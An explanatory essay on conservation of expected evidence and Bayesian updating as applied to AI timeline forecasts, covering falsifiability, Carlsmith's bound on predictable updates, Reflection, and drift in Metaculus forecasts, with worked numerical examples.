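# Conservation of expected evidence and the testability of AI timeline models

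## What is an AI timeline model, and when would it be unfalsifiable?

An AI timeline model is an explicit procedure that turns data and assumptions into a probability distribution over the date of an AI milestone. The milestone that attracts most interest is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or beats human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Definitions vary, and the forecast date can depend heavily on which one is used. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review of the field for the research organisation RAND, cites a 2023 survey of AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues. The median answer was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task, and 2116 for the full automation of labour.

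Critics often object that AI timeline forecasts are unfalsifiable, meaning that the forecaster never has to admit a mistake, whatever happens. To judge that objection, we need to understand roughly how the models work and what a probability means for an event that can happen only once.

*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), by Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and their colleagues at a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, describes a large timeline model and, in passing, a very small one. When they wrote, the leading AI companies were taking in about $20 billion a year, and that figure was growing about 4.1-fold annually. If that growth continued, revenue would reach $100 trillion, most of the world economy, around the end of 2031. The small model has two pieces of data (revenue and its growth rate), one assumption (the growth continues) and one decision about what to count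 as AGI (earning most of the world's income). If revenue only doubled each year, the date would move to about 2038. A modeller can run the calculation thousands of times, drawing the growth rate at random from a plausible range, to get a spread of dates with a probability attached to each. This is called Monte Carlo simulation, and the larger model works the same way with many more inputs.

### The kinds of model

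Some models forecast from historical base rates, using almost no information about present-day systems. Their forecasts are, as Holden Karnofsky puts it in *Forecasting transformative AI*, "based only on basic information" such as how many years people have been trying to build transformative AI.

Other timeline models estimate how much computing power AGI would need, usually by comparison with the human brain, and then project when developers will have that much. The best known is Ajeya Cotra's 2020 "biological anchors" report, which gave a median of about 2050.

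A third approach, used in the AI Futures model, extrapolates trends in what AI can do. The model starts from the evaluator METR's measurements of how long a task AI can handle. METR's headline figure, the time horizon, is the time a skilled human needs for tasks that an AI system completes 50% of the time. From 2019 to 2025, it doubled about every seven months. For the AI Futures model, Kokotajlo, Lifland and their colleagues use a stricter version, based on tasks that an AI system completes 80% of the time.

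Finally, expert surveys and platforms such as Metaculus pool the judgement of many forecasters. The Metaculus median for AGI was about 2033 in early 2026, on a less demanding definition than most. These are models only in a loose sense, because they combine forecasts by a rule but don't specify the reasoning behind each forecast.

### Reading a forecast

A single year is a poor summary of a forecast. At the end of 2025, Lifland himself put the chance of full automation of coding at 10% by mid-2027, 50% by mid-2032 and 90% by 2085. His median date was mid-2032, meaning he thought the milestone was as likely to come before then as after. The distribution is very lopsided, with five years between the 10% and 50% points and more than fifty between the 50% and 90% points. Reporting only "2032" leaves out most of his forecast, including the 10% chance that the milestone comes after 2085.

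Those numbers were Lifland's own, not the model's. With his preferred settings, the model had a median of late 2030. He made his own forecast about a year and a half later, mainly to allow for undiscovered mistakes in the model and possible shortages of training data. Kokotajlo's settings produced 2029, and he settled on 2030. These adjustments are small, but they matter for testing. If the trend in time horizons broke down next year, that would count against the model, but Lifland's overall forecast might move much less because he had already allowed for the model being wrong. An author who adjusts freely enough could keep the model's failures from ever changing their overall forecast. A claim that evidence has refuted a timeline is therefore ambiguous unless it specifies whether the timeline is the model's or the author's.

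### How evidence moves a probability

"A 30% chance of AGI by 2030" is usually read as a degree of belief, or credence, because AGI will arrive once or not at all, which rules out a frequency over repeated trials. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* sets out a rough way to measure credences using bets. Someone with a credence of 30% should be willing to pay up to $30 for a ticket that pays $100 if AGI arrives by 2030.

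The credence that a person holds before seeing some evidence is the prior, and the one they hold afterwards is the posterior. Bayes' rule connects them. It is easiest to use with odds, the probability that a hypothesis is true divided by the probability that it is false, so that 30% becomes 3 to 7. Write $H$ for the hypothesis and $E$ for the evidence:

$$\frac{P(H\mid E)}{P(\neg H\mid E)} = \frac{P(H)}{P(\neg H)} \times \frac{P(E\mid H)}{P(E\mid \neg H)}$$

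The vertical bar means "given that" and $\neg$ means "not". The last fraction, called the likelihood ratio, is the probability of the observation if the hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false.

A hypothetical forecaster gives 30% to AGI by 2030 and is waiting to see whether an AI system will run a six-month research project unaided next year. She thinks this has a 60% chance if AGI is coming by 2030 and a 20% chance if it is not. If it happens, the likelihood ratio is 3, so her odds rise from 3:7 to 9:7 and her probability rises to 56%. If it doesn't, the ratio is 40% over 80%, or one half, so her odds fall to 3:14 and her probability falls to about 18%. Conservation of expected evidence, a theorem about averages of future probabilities, links the two changes, so she could not choose them independently.

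An observation that is equally probable whether a hypothesis is true or false has a likelihood ratio of one and doesn't change the hypothesis's probability. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003), relevant evidence has to discriminate between the truth and the falsity of the hypothesis. A striking headline about AI may fail that test if it would have been just as likely with AGI fifty years away.

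The rule also doesn't determine the prior. A sceptic with a prior of 3% could agree with the forecaster about every likelihood and still reach only about 8% after the successful research project, while the forecaster reached 56%. Some philosophers consider any prior rational if the person's credences are coherent, while others want further rules against bias. Two people can therefore respond correctly to the same news and still have timelines that differ by decades.

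### Popper's criterion and its trouble with probabilities

Karl Popper (1902–1994), the philosopher of science who made falsifiability famous, argued that scientific theories differ from other theories because some possible observation would contradict them. Einstein's general relativity and Newton's physics gave different figures for how far the sun bends starlight, so Arthur Eddington's measurement during the 1919 eclipse had to contradict at least one of them. Popper also wrote that "criteria of refutation have to be laid down beforehand" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*). He did not consider unfalsifiable ideas worthless or meaningless, and he accepted that some become testable later.

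AGI arriving in 2029 wouldn't contradict a forecast of "a 30% chance of AGI by 2030", because 30% is not zero. Neither would 2030 ending without AGI, because the forecast implied a 70% chance of that outcome. The same is true of any probability strictly between 0% and 100%.

Popper knew that probabilistic claims were a problem for his falsifiability criterion. A fair coin could land heads a hundred times in a row, though this is extremely unlikely, so no number of tosses can logically refute the claim that a coin is fair. He therefore proposed a methodological rule that scientists should never explain a reproducible effect as a series of accidents. If the coin keeps landing heads whenever anyone tosses it, they should treat the claim that it is fair as false. Applying this rule requires repeating the experiment, which nobody can do with the arrival of AGI.

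Weather forecasters avoid this difficulty because they make many forecasts. If a forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain on a hundred different days and it rains on eighty of them, anyone can see that her record is bad. She is poorly calibrated, because events given a 30% chance should happen about 30% of the time. Sarma and colleagues observe that nobody can check calibration on AGI, since no AGI forecast has come true yet. They add that a good record on short-term, well-specified questions may not carry over to a long-term, vaguely defined one.

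A single outcome can still favour one forecaster over another. Suppose an optimist gave 90% to AGI by 2030, a pessimist gave 10%, and 2030 ends without it. The pessimist gave that outcome nine times the probability that the optimist did, so Bayes' rule shifts the odds between their views by a factor of nine. This is evidence against the optimist's forecast, but it does not contradict it. With forecasts of 60% and 30%, the factor is 70/40, which is less than two. The outcome on any one date is therefore only weak evidence between moderate forecasts, and it comes too late for anyone who wanted the forecast for planning. So it matters a great deal whether events before the deadline can also count as evidence.

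### Three complaints under one word

People who call an AI timeline unfalsifiable may be making any of three complaints, and a forecaster can deserve one without deserving the others.

One way a timeline model can be unfalsifiable is that every outcome counts as support for it. Anna raises her probability of AGI by 2030 when a company's new system impresses her, because she thinks progress is fast. She also raises it when a new system disappoints her, because she thinks the company is hiding its best work. Popper made the same criticism of psychoanalysis. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* retells his example, in which one man pushes a child into the water to drown it and another dives in to save a child. The psychoanalyst explains the drowning by repression and the rescue by sublimation, the redirection of a base impulse towards a worthy end.

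Anna raises her probability of AGI by 2030 whether a new system impresses or disappoints. This is worse than an unscientific attitude, because it violates a theorem of probability called conservation of expected evidence. If an impressive system is more likely given AGI by 2030 than otherwise, a disappointing one must be less likely, since the two probabilities add up to 100% in either case. Her beliefs about corporate secrecy could lead her to treat a disappointing release as evidence for AGI by 2030, but then an impressive release would have to lower her probability.

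A different complaint is that no outcome short of AGI would change the forecast. Boris gives AGI a 50% chance by 2040 and holds that no benchmark result, product or failed project before then bears on that figure, because he thinks the decisive idea will come without warning. This violates no theorem of probability. He assigns a likelihood ratio of one to everything short of AGI, which is the correct way to treat some subjects. Someone who gives a lottery ticket one chance in a million, for example, has no reason to revise that figure before the draw. People object to Boris's model because they suspect that a forecast unaffected by either achievements or failures carries no information. Whether they are right depends on which achievements and failures should have changed the forecast, and working that out takes more analysis than Anna's case did.

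The last complaint is that the forecaster revises the date after each miss. Clara predicted AGI by 2020, changed the date to 2026 after 2020 passed, and now expects it by 2033. This complaint is hard to reconcile with the one about Boris, since events can change a forecast that somebody keeps revising. Popper's example was Marxism, which he thought had begun as a testable theory and survived its failed predictions only because its defenders kept adding excuses.

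Yet he did not object to all revision. When Uranus strayed from the orbit that Newton's laws implied, astronomers kept the laws and supposed that an unseen planet was pulling on it. They calculated where the planet had to be, and in 1846 observers found Neptune. The revision was legitimate because it produced a new prediction that could have failed.

In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec expected AGI in 2010. In 1999, eleven years before that date, he changed his estimate to 2040, so he was not excusing a missed prediction. Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala analysed past predictions and found that forecasters tend to put AGI about 15 to 25 years away no matter when they are asked, though the dataset was limited. Clara seems to fit this pattern. But a forecaster whose date has just passed without AGI has to name a later one, so the revision alone is not enough to fault her. We would also need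 to know what else she predicted each time and whether she could have foreseen the next revision.

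## What does conservation of expected evidence require of a forecast?

Conservation of expected evidence is the theorem that a forecaster's present probability equals the average of the probabilities she might hold after the next piece of evidence, weighting each by how likely she thinks it is. The proof is short. A hypothesis $H$ can be true together with an observation $E$ or true without it, and there is no other way for it to be true, so

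$$P(H) = P(H \text{ and } E) + P(H \text{ and } \neg E)$$

The probability of two things together is the probability of one multiplied by the probability of the other given the first. Substituting that into each term gives

$$P(H) = P(H\mid E)\,P(E) + P(H\mid \neg E)\,P(\neg E)$$

On the left is what she believes now. On the right are the two probabilities she could hold after looking, each multiplied by her chance of ending up there. Since $P(E)$ and $P(\neg E)$ add up to one, we can subtract $P(H)$ from both sides and get a version about changes, which a reader posted under Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay on the theorem:

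$$0 = [P(H\mid E) - P(H)]\,P(E) + [P(H\mid \neg E) - P(H)]\,P(\neg E)$$

Each bracket is the amount by which her probability would move. If she is unsure whether $E$ will happen, both weights are positive, so the brackets must have opposite signs or both be zero. Their relative sizes depend on the weights. If $E$ is nine times as likely to happen as not, her probability must move nine times as far if it doesn't happen as if it does.

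Yudkowsky, an AI researcher, gave the theorem its present name in 2007, but the result is much older. Statisticians call it the law of iterated expectations or the law of total expectation, and LessWrong, the discussion forum that hosts his essay, lists both as alternative names. The law applies to any uncertain quantity $Y$. If you work out the average of $Y$ separately for each thing you might learn, and then average those averages, you get the overall average of $Y$. The theorem is the case where $Y$ is 1 if the hypothesis is true and 0 if it is false, so that the average of $Y$ is the probability of the hypothesis. The theorem doesn't depend on a Bayesian view of probability. Bayesians add the claim that someone who observes $E$ should then adopt $P(H\mid E)$ as her new probability.

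### Evidence that can only point one way

*Conservation of Expected Evidence* (Yudkowsky, 2007) introduced the rule with an example from the German witch trials. Friedrich Spee, a Jesuit who had heard the confessions of condemned women, published *Cautio Criminalis* anonymously in 1631. In the translated extract *A Skeptic Looks at Witch Hunting*, he follows an imaginary defendant called Gaia through the courts. The judges treat an immoral life as strong evidence of witchcraft, and a good life as equally strong evidence because witches try to appear virtuous. They take fear in prison as a sign of a guilty conscience, and calm as typical of witches, who boast of their innocence. If a woman flees after hearing that someone has denounced her, they say this proves her guilt, and if she stays, they say the devil is holding her in place. If she refutes every charge, they count that as new evidence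 against her because only a witch would be so eloquent.

The judges make the same mistake as Anna, who took both impressive and disappointing AI systems as signs of AGI by 2030. If a good life is evidence of witchcraft, a bad life should have been evidence that Gaia was innocent. A judge who knows before asking that either answer will make him more suspicious learns nothing from the answer.

Yudkowsky points out that anyone following a single case would hear only one branch of the argument, and he says this is why scientists write down their predictions before an experiment. Similarly, readers of AI commentary see how a commentator interpreted the system a company released, but seldom how the same person would have interpreted a better or worse one, so Anna could have sounded reasonable every time.

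Yudkowsky also concludes that nobody can legitimately plan an investigation expecting it to make them more confident on average. A forecaster who believes in short timelines can commission as many studies of AI progress as she likes and choose them cleverly, but by her own estimate their average effect on her probability of short timelines is zero.

### A milestone on the way to AGI

Suppose a forecaster gives a 50% chance to AGI by the end of 2030. She is watching for a milestone in 2027, say an AI system that runs a company's software team for a month without help. She thinks the milestone has an 80% chance of happening if AGI is coming by 2030 and a 40% chance if it isn't. Overall, then, she expects it with probability $0.5 \times 0.8 + 0.5 \times 0.4 = 60\%$. Bayes' rule gives her two possible future forecasts:

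$$P(H\mid E) = \frac{0.5 \times 0.8}{0.6} \approx 67\% \qquad P(H\mid \neg E) = \frac{0.5 \times 0.2}{0.4} = 25\%$$

Success would raise her forecast from 50% to about 67%, and failure would lower it to 25%. Success has a 60% chance, so the smaller but more likely rise balances the larger drop, and her expected forecast is still 50% (0.6 × 67% + 0.4 × 25%).

She might instead say that success would take her to 67% but failure would leave her at 50%, because research is unpredictable and one missed milestone proves little. Her future forecast would then average $0.6 \times 67\% + 0.4 \times 50\% \approx 60\%$, ten points above her stated forecast. No repair lets success shorten her timeline while failure leaves it unchanged. If she raised her present forecast to 60%, a failure that left her at 50% would lower it by ten points. She could also decide that success wouldn't change her forecast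 either.

How far each outcome moves her forecast depends on how surprising that outcome is. The table shows this for milestones of different difficulty, with a starting forecast of 50% in every row.

| Milestone | Chance if AGI by 2030 | Chance if not | Overall chance | Forecast after success | Forecast after failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderately hard | 80% | 40% | 60% | 67% | 25% |
| Almost certain | 95% | 85% | 90% | 53% | 25% |
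| Long shot | 15% | 5% | 10% | 75% | 47% |

Passing an almost certain milestone raises her probability by only three points, while missing it lowers it by 25. For the long shot the sizes are reversed, so success would move her much more than failure. Forecasters often play down a failure by saying they never really expected success that year. That is a claim about $P(E)$. If it is true, success would have been a surprise, and the forecaster should have been ready to make a large update had it come. A note of her expectations from the year before would show whether she was.

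Results are seldom a plain success or failure, but the theorem holds for any set of outcomes that covers every possibility without overlap. For example, we can split the 60% chance of success into full success (50% likely if AGI is coming by 2030 and 20% if not) and partial success (30% and 20%). Her probability of AGI by 2030 would then rise to 71% after full success or 60% after partial success, and fall to 25% after failure. The average, weighted by the chance of each result, is still 50%. So she can consistently raise her probability after a partial success that newspapers report as a disappointment, but she cannot raise it after every possible result.

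### How far a small probability can be expected to grow

The rule also limits how confident a forecaster can be that a low forecast will rise. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2023) writes in *Predictable updating about AI risk* that forecasters should never give more than a $1/x$ chance to their probability growing $x$-fold. They should be at most 50% confident that it will ever double, and at most 10% confident that it will ever grow tenfold.

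Here is why. Take a forecaster whose probability is now $p$ and who will revise it many times. Suppose she decides that if it ever reaches $xp$, she will write that number down and stop revising. Each revision before that point changes her probability by zero on average, and after she stops the change is exactly zero. Her final number therefore still averages $p$. Let $c$ be the chance that she reaches $xp$ and stops. In those cases her final number is at least $xp$, and in all the others it is at least zero, because a probability cannot be negative. The average is therefore at least $c$ times $xp$:

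$$p \ge c \times xp, \qquad \text{so} \qquad c \le \frac{1}{x}$$

The number of revisions does not appear in the result, so the limit holds however many she makes. Her decision to stop does not matter either, since it affects only what happens after she has reached $xp$.

The limit is a special case of an inequality that Jean Ville formulated in 1939 for martingales, which are sequences whose expected next value always equals the present one. *p-value peeking and estimating extrema* (2020) proves the general version with the same stopping argument. According to *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022), the actual probability is usually quite close to the limit in practice. It can be much lower when a sequence jumps past the threshold. For example, if the only news that could raise a 1% forecast would take it straight to 50%, the chance of its ever passing 10% is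 at most 2%, compared with a limit of 10%.

A person who gives a 1% chance to AGI by 2030 should therefore think there is at most a 50% chance that her forecast will ever reach 2%, a 10% chance that it will ever reach 10%, and a 2% chance that it will ever reach 50%. She can also use the inequality to check her present forecast. If she thinks there is a 20% chance of an AI system next year that would push her to 10%, her present forecast has to be at least $0.2 \times 10\% = 2\%$. Either her 1% is too low, or she has overestimated how likely the system is to appear or how much it would raise her forecast.

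Carlsmith writes about the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI, not the date of AGI, but the arithmetic is the same. One of his examples is a sceptic who stays below one in a thousand until the argument for catastrophe appears in a journal such as *Nature*. If such a paper has a 10% chance of appearing, and would take the sceptic above 1%, then the sceptic should already be above one in a thousand. The philosopher David Thorstad once put the risk at about one in five million, which allows at most a one in ten thousand chance of ever seeing evidence that would raise it to 0.2%. The same limit applies to people who are nearly certain of catastrophe. Someone at 99.99% gives survival one chance in ten thousand, so they should think there is at most a 1% chance that they will ever drop to 99%.

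The limit is harder to apply to other people's past forecasts. Someone who moved from 1% to 30% gave that move at most one chance in thirty beforehand, but improbable things do happen. Looking at many forecasters doesn't help much. If a hundred of them all went from 1% to 30%, they were probably reacting to the same news, so their moves are closer to one piece of evidence of bad forecasting than to a hundred.

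When $x$ is barely greater than one, the limit allows a rise to be almost certain. Alexander Pruss (2023), in *Predictability of future credence changes*, shows that someone who revises only at separate moments cannot be certain that her probability will ever be higher than it is now. Someone who revises continuously can be, as a story by the philosopher Alan Hájek illustrates. A cable installer will come after 8 a.m. and no later than 4 p.m., with equal chances of morning and afternoon. There is sure to be some moment just after 8 when he hasn't arrived and an afternoon visit has become slightly more likely than 50%. If every minute is equally likely, there is a 75% chance that he will not have come by 10 a.m., and the probability of an afternoon visit will then be 67%. In the remaining 25% of cases he has already come and the probability is zero. The average is still 50%, and the chance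 of growing by a factor of 4/3 is exactly 3/4, the most that the limit allows.

### Conditions on the rule

The theorem applies to a fixed proposition, such as "AGI by the end of 2030" with the definition of AGI held constant. It does not apply to "AGI within five years", because the deadline moves every day and a forecaster can change her probability without learning anything. A median date is not the probability of any proposition, so the theorem does not require it to stay the same even on average, and a median that drifts in one direction does not necessarily violate the theorem.

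The forecaster must also update by Bayes' rule. The derivation uses her current conditional probabilities, so it describes her future forecasts only if she adopts those probabilities when the evidence comes in. A forecaster who finds an error in her spreadsheet, or thinks of an argument she had missed, changes her forecast for a reason the equation leaves out.

The average change in a forecast is calculated using the forecaster's own probabilities. An engineer at an AI company who already knows that next month's system passes the milestone can confidently predict that the forecaster's estimate will rise from 50% to 67%. This doesn't show that the forecaster made a mistake, because she didn't know what the engineer knew, and the average change was zero by her own probabilities.

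The most troublesome condition is that a forecaster must trust her later self. Carlsmith gives an example involving GPT-6, which was hypothetical when he wrote. A forecaster gives an 80% chance to GPT-6 being "scary smart". She would put the probability of catastrophe at 50% if it is and 10% if it isn't, so she should be at 42% now. But danger feels less real from a distance, and today she guesses 20% and 10% for the two cases, which gives 18%. She would therefore agree now to sell, for $30, a ticket that pays $100 in a catastrophe, with the sale to happen only if GPT-6 turns out scary smart. She expects the ticket to be worth $20 to her in that case. If GPT-6 does turn out scary smart, she will value the ticket at $50 and have to sell it for $30.

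Her present and future numbers conflict, but the theorem doesn't show which one to correct. Carlsmith mentions people with a phobia of flying, who know they will think a crash much more likely once they are on board. That shouldn't make them more afraid today. About AI, he generally trusts his later self, who will have seen more, though he admits that this is a judgement call. He adds that a person who would defer to a more frightened future self should also defer to a calmer one.

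### Reflection and where it fails

Philosophers have studied this kind of trust since 1984, when Bas van Fraassen proposed a principle called Reflection. Write $Cr_0$ for a person's credences now and $Cr_1$ for her credences at some later time. Reflection requires that

$$Cr_0(A \mid Cr_1(A) = r) = r$$

In other words, on the supposition that she will later believe $A$ to degree $r$, she should believe it to degree $r$ now. Her present credence should therefore equal her expected future credence, so Reflection is conservation of expected evidence stated in terms of her future opinions. Van Fraassen defended Reflection with a Dutch book argument: a bookmaker can offer anyone who violates it a series of bets, each of which she considers fair, that together guarantee her a loss.

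Briggs (2009), in *Distorted Reflection*, collects the standard counterexamples. One is a drug, LSQ, that makes people 99% confident they can fly by flapping their arms. Knowing that you will take LSQ tomorrow is no reason to believe today that you can fly. In another, you are eating spaghetti, but you know that you will later forget this and give it a 10% chance, because you have spaghetti at one dinner in ten. You should not drop to 10% while you are eating it. In a third, a coin toss decides whether monks take you to Shangri-La by the mountains or by the sea, and anyone who goes by sea has their memories replaced with memories of mountains. If you are in the mountains, you know it, but you also know that on arrival you will be only 50% sure you came that way. Van Fraassen (1995) compares most such objections to the story of Ulysses, who foresaw that the sirens' song would disorder his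 mind.

In other cases, your future self is biased but not drugged or forgetful. In one, your friend Persi, a magician, is about to tell you how a coin landed. You are 90% sure that he knows, but he is so persuasive that you will be certain of whatever he says. In another, you are thinking of enrolling at a university whose professors hold that people may choose their beliefs, and you expect to leave believing in God, but the prospect of enrolling is not evidence that God exists.

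Briggs proposes a qualified version that follows from the axioms of probability and a few idealising assumptions. It applies to a person only if she is certain that she will update by Bayes' rule and that whatever she takes herself to have learned will be true. LSQ, the spaghetti dinner, Shangri-La and Persi each break at least one of these conditions. The qualified version can still apply to another supposed counterexample, in which a scientist at a small university thinks she has made a great discovery but knows that scientists in her position usually come to doubt their discoveries within three months, with good reason. Briggs argues that if she expects her later doubts to rest on true and properly weighed evidence, she should have them now.

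Hardly anyone is certain of their own future rationality, so Briggs also gives a version for imperfect people:

$$Cr_0(A \mid Cr_1(A) = r) = r - D_r$$

Here $D_r$ is the amount by which she expects her later credence to overshoot what the evidence supports. Persi's report of heads is right 95% of the time, because he knows the result 90% of the time and guesses correctly in half of the remaining cases. Your credence in heads will be 100% after his report, so $D_r$ is five points, and if you suppose now that you will become certain of heads, your credence should be only 95%. A forecaster can correct for product launches in the same way. If she expects to leave a launch with 70% credence in AGI by 2030, and thinks the staging will account for ten of those points, she should count the launch as 60% in her present average.

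Briggs accepts that the bookmaker's bets work but denies that they expose incoherent beliefs. The bets exploit a person's suspicion that she will reason badly later, and she can suspect this without being inconsistent now.

Bias of this kind can show up in a long record of judgements. *Martingale Score* (2025) tests language models for it, treating a model's stated confidence at the start of its written reasoning as the prior and its confidence at the end as the posterior. A model violates the rule if it systematically moves further towards the side it already favoured, a tendency the paper calls belief entrenchment. A reasoner with well-calibrated starting probabilities would show no such tendency over many questions. AGI forecasters make only a few revisions each, so a comparable test on them would be much weaker.

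### Misuses

It is easy to apply the rule too broadly. In *Mistakes with Conservation of Expected Evidence*, Abram Demski (2019) lists six errors, some of which he made himself, and states how confident he is about each.

Demski applies the slogan that "yes" requires the possibility of "no" to checking whether he is awake. He can look around and think about it, and the check seems reliable, but in a dream he would never carry it out properly, so he never gets the answer "asleep". The failure to observe a "yes" must therefore balance the observation of one, even if that failure is just silence. He holds the core claim with mathematical confidence but is less sure about dreams. This matters for AI timelines because companies announce breakthroughs but rarely announce their absence. Suppose a company has a 30% chance of announcing a major advance this year if AGI is coming by 2030 and a 10%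 chance otherwise. A forecaster who starts at 50% for AGI by 2030 should move to 75% after an announcement and to about 44% after a year without one, even though no one has published any bad news.

Two more of the errors concern arguments from people with an agenda. Demski used to think that once you know why someone really holds a view, you can ignore the arguments they offer for it. By that rule, you would reject a valid mathematical proof because its author had only looked for proofs on one side. He suggests instead estimating how convincing a case the person could have made anyway, given how selectively they chose their evidence, and updating on the difference between that estimate and the case they actually made. A polished demonstration from an AI company is then evidence for short timelines only if it is better than the company could have staged if AGI were far off. If it is worse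 than that, it is evidence against short timelines, however impressive it looks. The other error is to believe that you cannot credibly say something while you are under pressure to say it. Demski suggests admitting to the pressure and speaking anyway, but has low confidence in this advice.

The opposite mistake is to assume that a person who cannot give reasons must be wrong. People often know things they cannot put into words. The theorem seems to support the assumption, since a good reason would have raised your probability and its absence should therefore lower it. But Demski argues with moderate confidence that, in a high-trust setting, treating silence as a refutation will often move your probability in the wrong direction. For example, an experienced engineer's unexplained doubts about a deadline may deserve some weight.

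Demski also rejects a popular argument for modesty, which holds that you should discount your own reasoning against the mainstream because most people who trust theirs are overconfident. He replies that the theorem applies to everything you know, including the details of your argument, and not just to the fact that you belong to a large and unreliable class. He is more than 80% confident that this conclusion holds in over 90% of realistic cases. By the modesty argument, an AI forecaster should dismiss her model because most past predictions of imminent AGI failed. She should count that record as evidence, but she shouldn't stop there if her model uses data that the earlier forecasters lacked.

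The most damaging misuse of the principle in arguments about timelines is the claim that you can never predict which direction you will update. Demski's counterexample is a universal law that you already believe. A single exception would refute it, so each day without one must strengthen your belief slightly, and you can be as confident of that strengthening as you are of the law. In Carlsmith's simpler example, someone who is 99% sure that Donald Trump has won an election is about to open the newspaper. She should expect a 99% chance that her probability will rise by one point and a 1% chance that it will fall by 99 points, which makes the expected change zero. The forecaster with the almost certain milestone is in much the same position, since she knows in advance that she has a 90% chance of shortening her timeline slightly.

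## Is a forecast that keeps moving in one direction irrational?

In 2022, as Metaculus users were revising their date for a weak form of AGI, Yudkowsky complained of "watching others slowly update in excruciatingly predictable directions" that he had taken six years earlier. Conservation of expected evidence seems to forbid such predictable updates, and he thought a sane person's beliefs should follow a random walk. He wondered whether Metaculus users would do better by predicting what their forecast would be in three years.

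One large revision came after DeepMind released Gato, a single neural network that could play video games, caption images and chat. Yudkowsky said that he hadn't updated at all. Kokotajlo agreed that Metaculus should have moved sooner, because Gato only combined components that researchers had already published. But David Johnston, who was forecasting on the question, moved his date from 2034 to 2026 because Gato removed his doubt that anyone would bother to build one system for both language and games, which the question required. Kokotajlo and Johnston were replying to Jotto999 (2022), who objected in *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records* that Yudkowsky had never published a set of numerical forecasts that anyone could score.

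The dispute raises a more general question about drift, a run of revisions that mostly go in one direction. The blogger Scott Alexander was puzzled by a Metaculus forecast about the war in Ukraine that fell almost every day. *Is Metaculus Slow to Update?* quotes him as saying that investors would never let a stock fall for twenty days in a row, because by about the tenth day somebody would bet on a further fall and bring the price down at once.

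### Likely small moves and unlikely large ones

Gregory Lewis replied in *Rational predictions often update predictably* (2022) that the theorem fixes only the average of a forecaster's future probabilities. Those probabilities can still be skewed, or lopsided around the average, so a likely small rise can balance an unlikely large fall, as it did for the newspaper reader who was almost sure that Trump had won.

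The same thing happens in stock markets. A reader of *Is Metaculus Slow to Update?* gave the example of a company whose shares trade at $100 when a buyer offers $200. The price jumps to about $170 and then rises slowly towards $200 as the deal approaches completion. Everyone expects the slow rise, but nobody can profit from it on average, because the deal sometimes collapses and the price falls back to $100.

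Lewis argues that drift is normal whenever a forecaster favours one side and expects to learn more. In January 2022 Metaculus gave Emmanuel Macron a 60% chance of re-election as president of France. A forecaster who agreed should have expected the next piece of news to favour Macron, since she thought he would probably win. In Lewis's example, good news raises her forecast to 63% and bad news lowers it to 54%. Bad news moves the forecast twice as far, so the theorem requires good news to be twice as likely. Her forecast therefore has a two-in-three chance of rising, and if Macron is on course to win, it may well rise many times in a row.

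But how strongly the starting probability predicts the next move depends on the evidence. Suppose each piece of news points to the eventual winner, whoever that is, 55% of the time. Starting from 60%, the chance that the next piece favours Macron is only $0.6 \times 0.55 + 0.4 \times 0.45 = 51\%$. A forecaster who gets such news and revises upwards twenty times in a row has either had an unlikely run of news or is updating too slowly on what she already knew. Starting above 50% explains why her forecast will probably end up higher, but it does not by itself explain why the forecast rose every time.

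A forecast can also drift towards something that the forecaster thinks will not happen. In an example Carlsmith credits to Katja Grace, a person in a boat is 80% sure that there is a waterfall two miles downriver. She knows that if there isn't one, a sign at the one-mile point will say so. If there is a waterfall, it has a 10% chance of being big enough to kill her, so her overall chance of dying is 8%. She will probably reach the one-mile point, see no sign and raise that chance to 10%, but there is a 20% chance that she will see the sign and lower it to zero. The weighted average is still 8%, although she will probably become more worried about a death that she expects to escape. A sceptic about AGI could be in the same position. If he thinks AI spending has an 80% chance of growing for three more years, and gives AGI by 2035 a 10% chance if it does and none if it doesn't, he should think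 it likely that his probability will rise from 8% to 10%.

Carlsmith attaches two conditions to the example. The person in the boat must be unable to hear from upstream how big the waterfall is, or she would probably start to feel safer before she reached it. The predictable rise is also only from 8% to 10%, so if she sees no sign and finds herself at 50%, the missing sign cannot explain the change. In cases unlike this one, Carlsmith thinks people should usually expect to become more confident in what they already believe, so a sceptic who keeps becoming less sceptical has a reason to re-examine their original estimate.

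### Should she jump to the end of the trend?

People who notice a forecast drifting sometimes tell the forecaster to "just update all the way", meaning to adopt the trend's endpoint now. *Somewhat against "just update all the way"* gives a case where this is bad advice. A forecaster believes that AI will cause a catastrophe unless researchers find a way to make advanced systems safe, and that they could find it at any time. Each year without a solution leaves less time to find one, so her probability of catastrophe rises slowly. A convincing solution would lower it sharply. If she adopted the endpoint now, she would be ignoring the chance of that solution.

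The advice does suit someone whose doubts rest on one specific obstacle. If he has said that AGI is far off only because AI systems cannot plan, and then they learn to plan, he should drop the whole objection at once rather than a little each year.

A reader's comment on the essay adds that a drifting forecaster may already have updated too much. Suppose she hears one acquaintance after another announce a belief in short timelines, and raises her own probability of them a little each time. If the same technical result persuaded all of them, she has counted it once for each acquaintance and should lower her probability, even though it has been rising. We can't tell from drift alone whether she has updated too little or too much.

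### A constant chance each year

Deadlines also cause drift. Suppose that AGI could arrive at any moment with a hazard rate of 10% a year, where the hazard rate is the chance per unit of time that an event happens, given that it hasn't happened yet. Suppose also that nothing gives advance warning, so the only news is whether AGI has arrived. The chance of waiting $t$ years without it is $e^{-0.1t}$, and the chance that it arrives within a ten-year window is

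$$1 - e^{-1} \approx 63\%$$

If five years pass without AGI, only five years of the window remain, and the chance falls to $1 - e^{-0.5} \approx 39\%$. The forecaster has cut her probability by 24 points without changing her mind about anything, and at the start she could have predicted this cut with 61% confidence.

In the other 39% of cases, AGI arrives during the first five years and her probability goes to 100%. (The figure of 39% appears twice because the two halves of the window are equally long.) Her expected probability at the five-year mark is therefore

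$$0.393 \times 100\% + 0.607 \times 39.3\% \approx 63.2\%$$

which is exactly where she started. A 39% chance of rising by 37 points balances a 61% chance of falling by 24. She would gain nothing by anticipating the fall and saying 39% on the first day, because AGI would then arrive within the window far more often than she had said.

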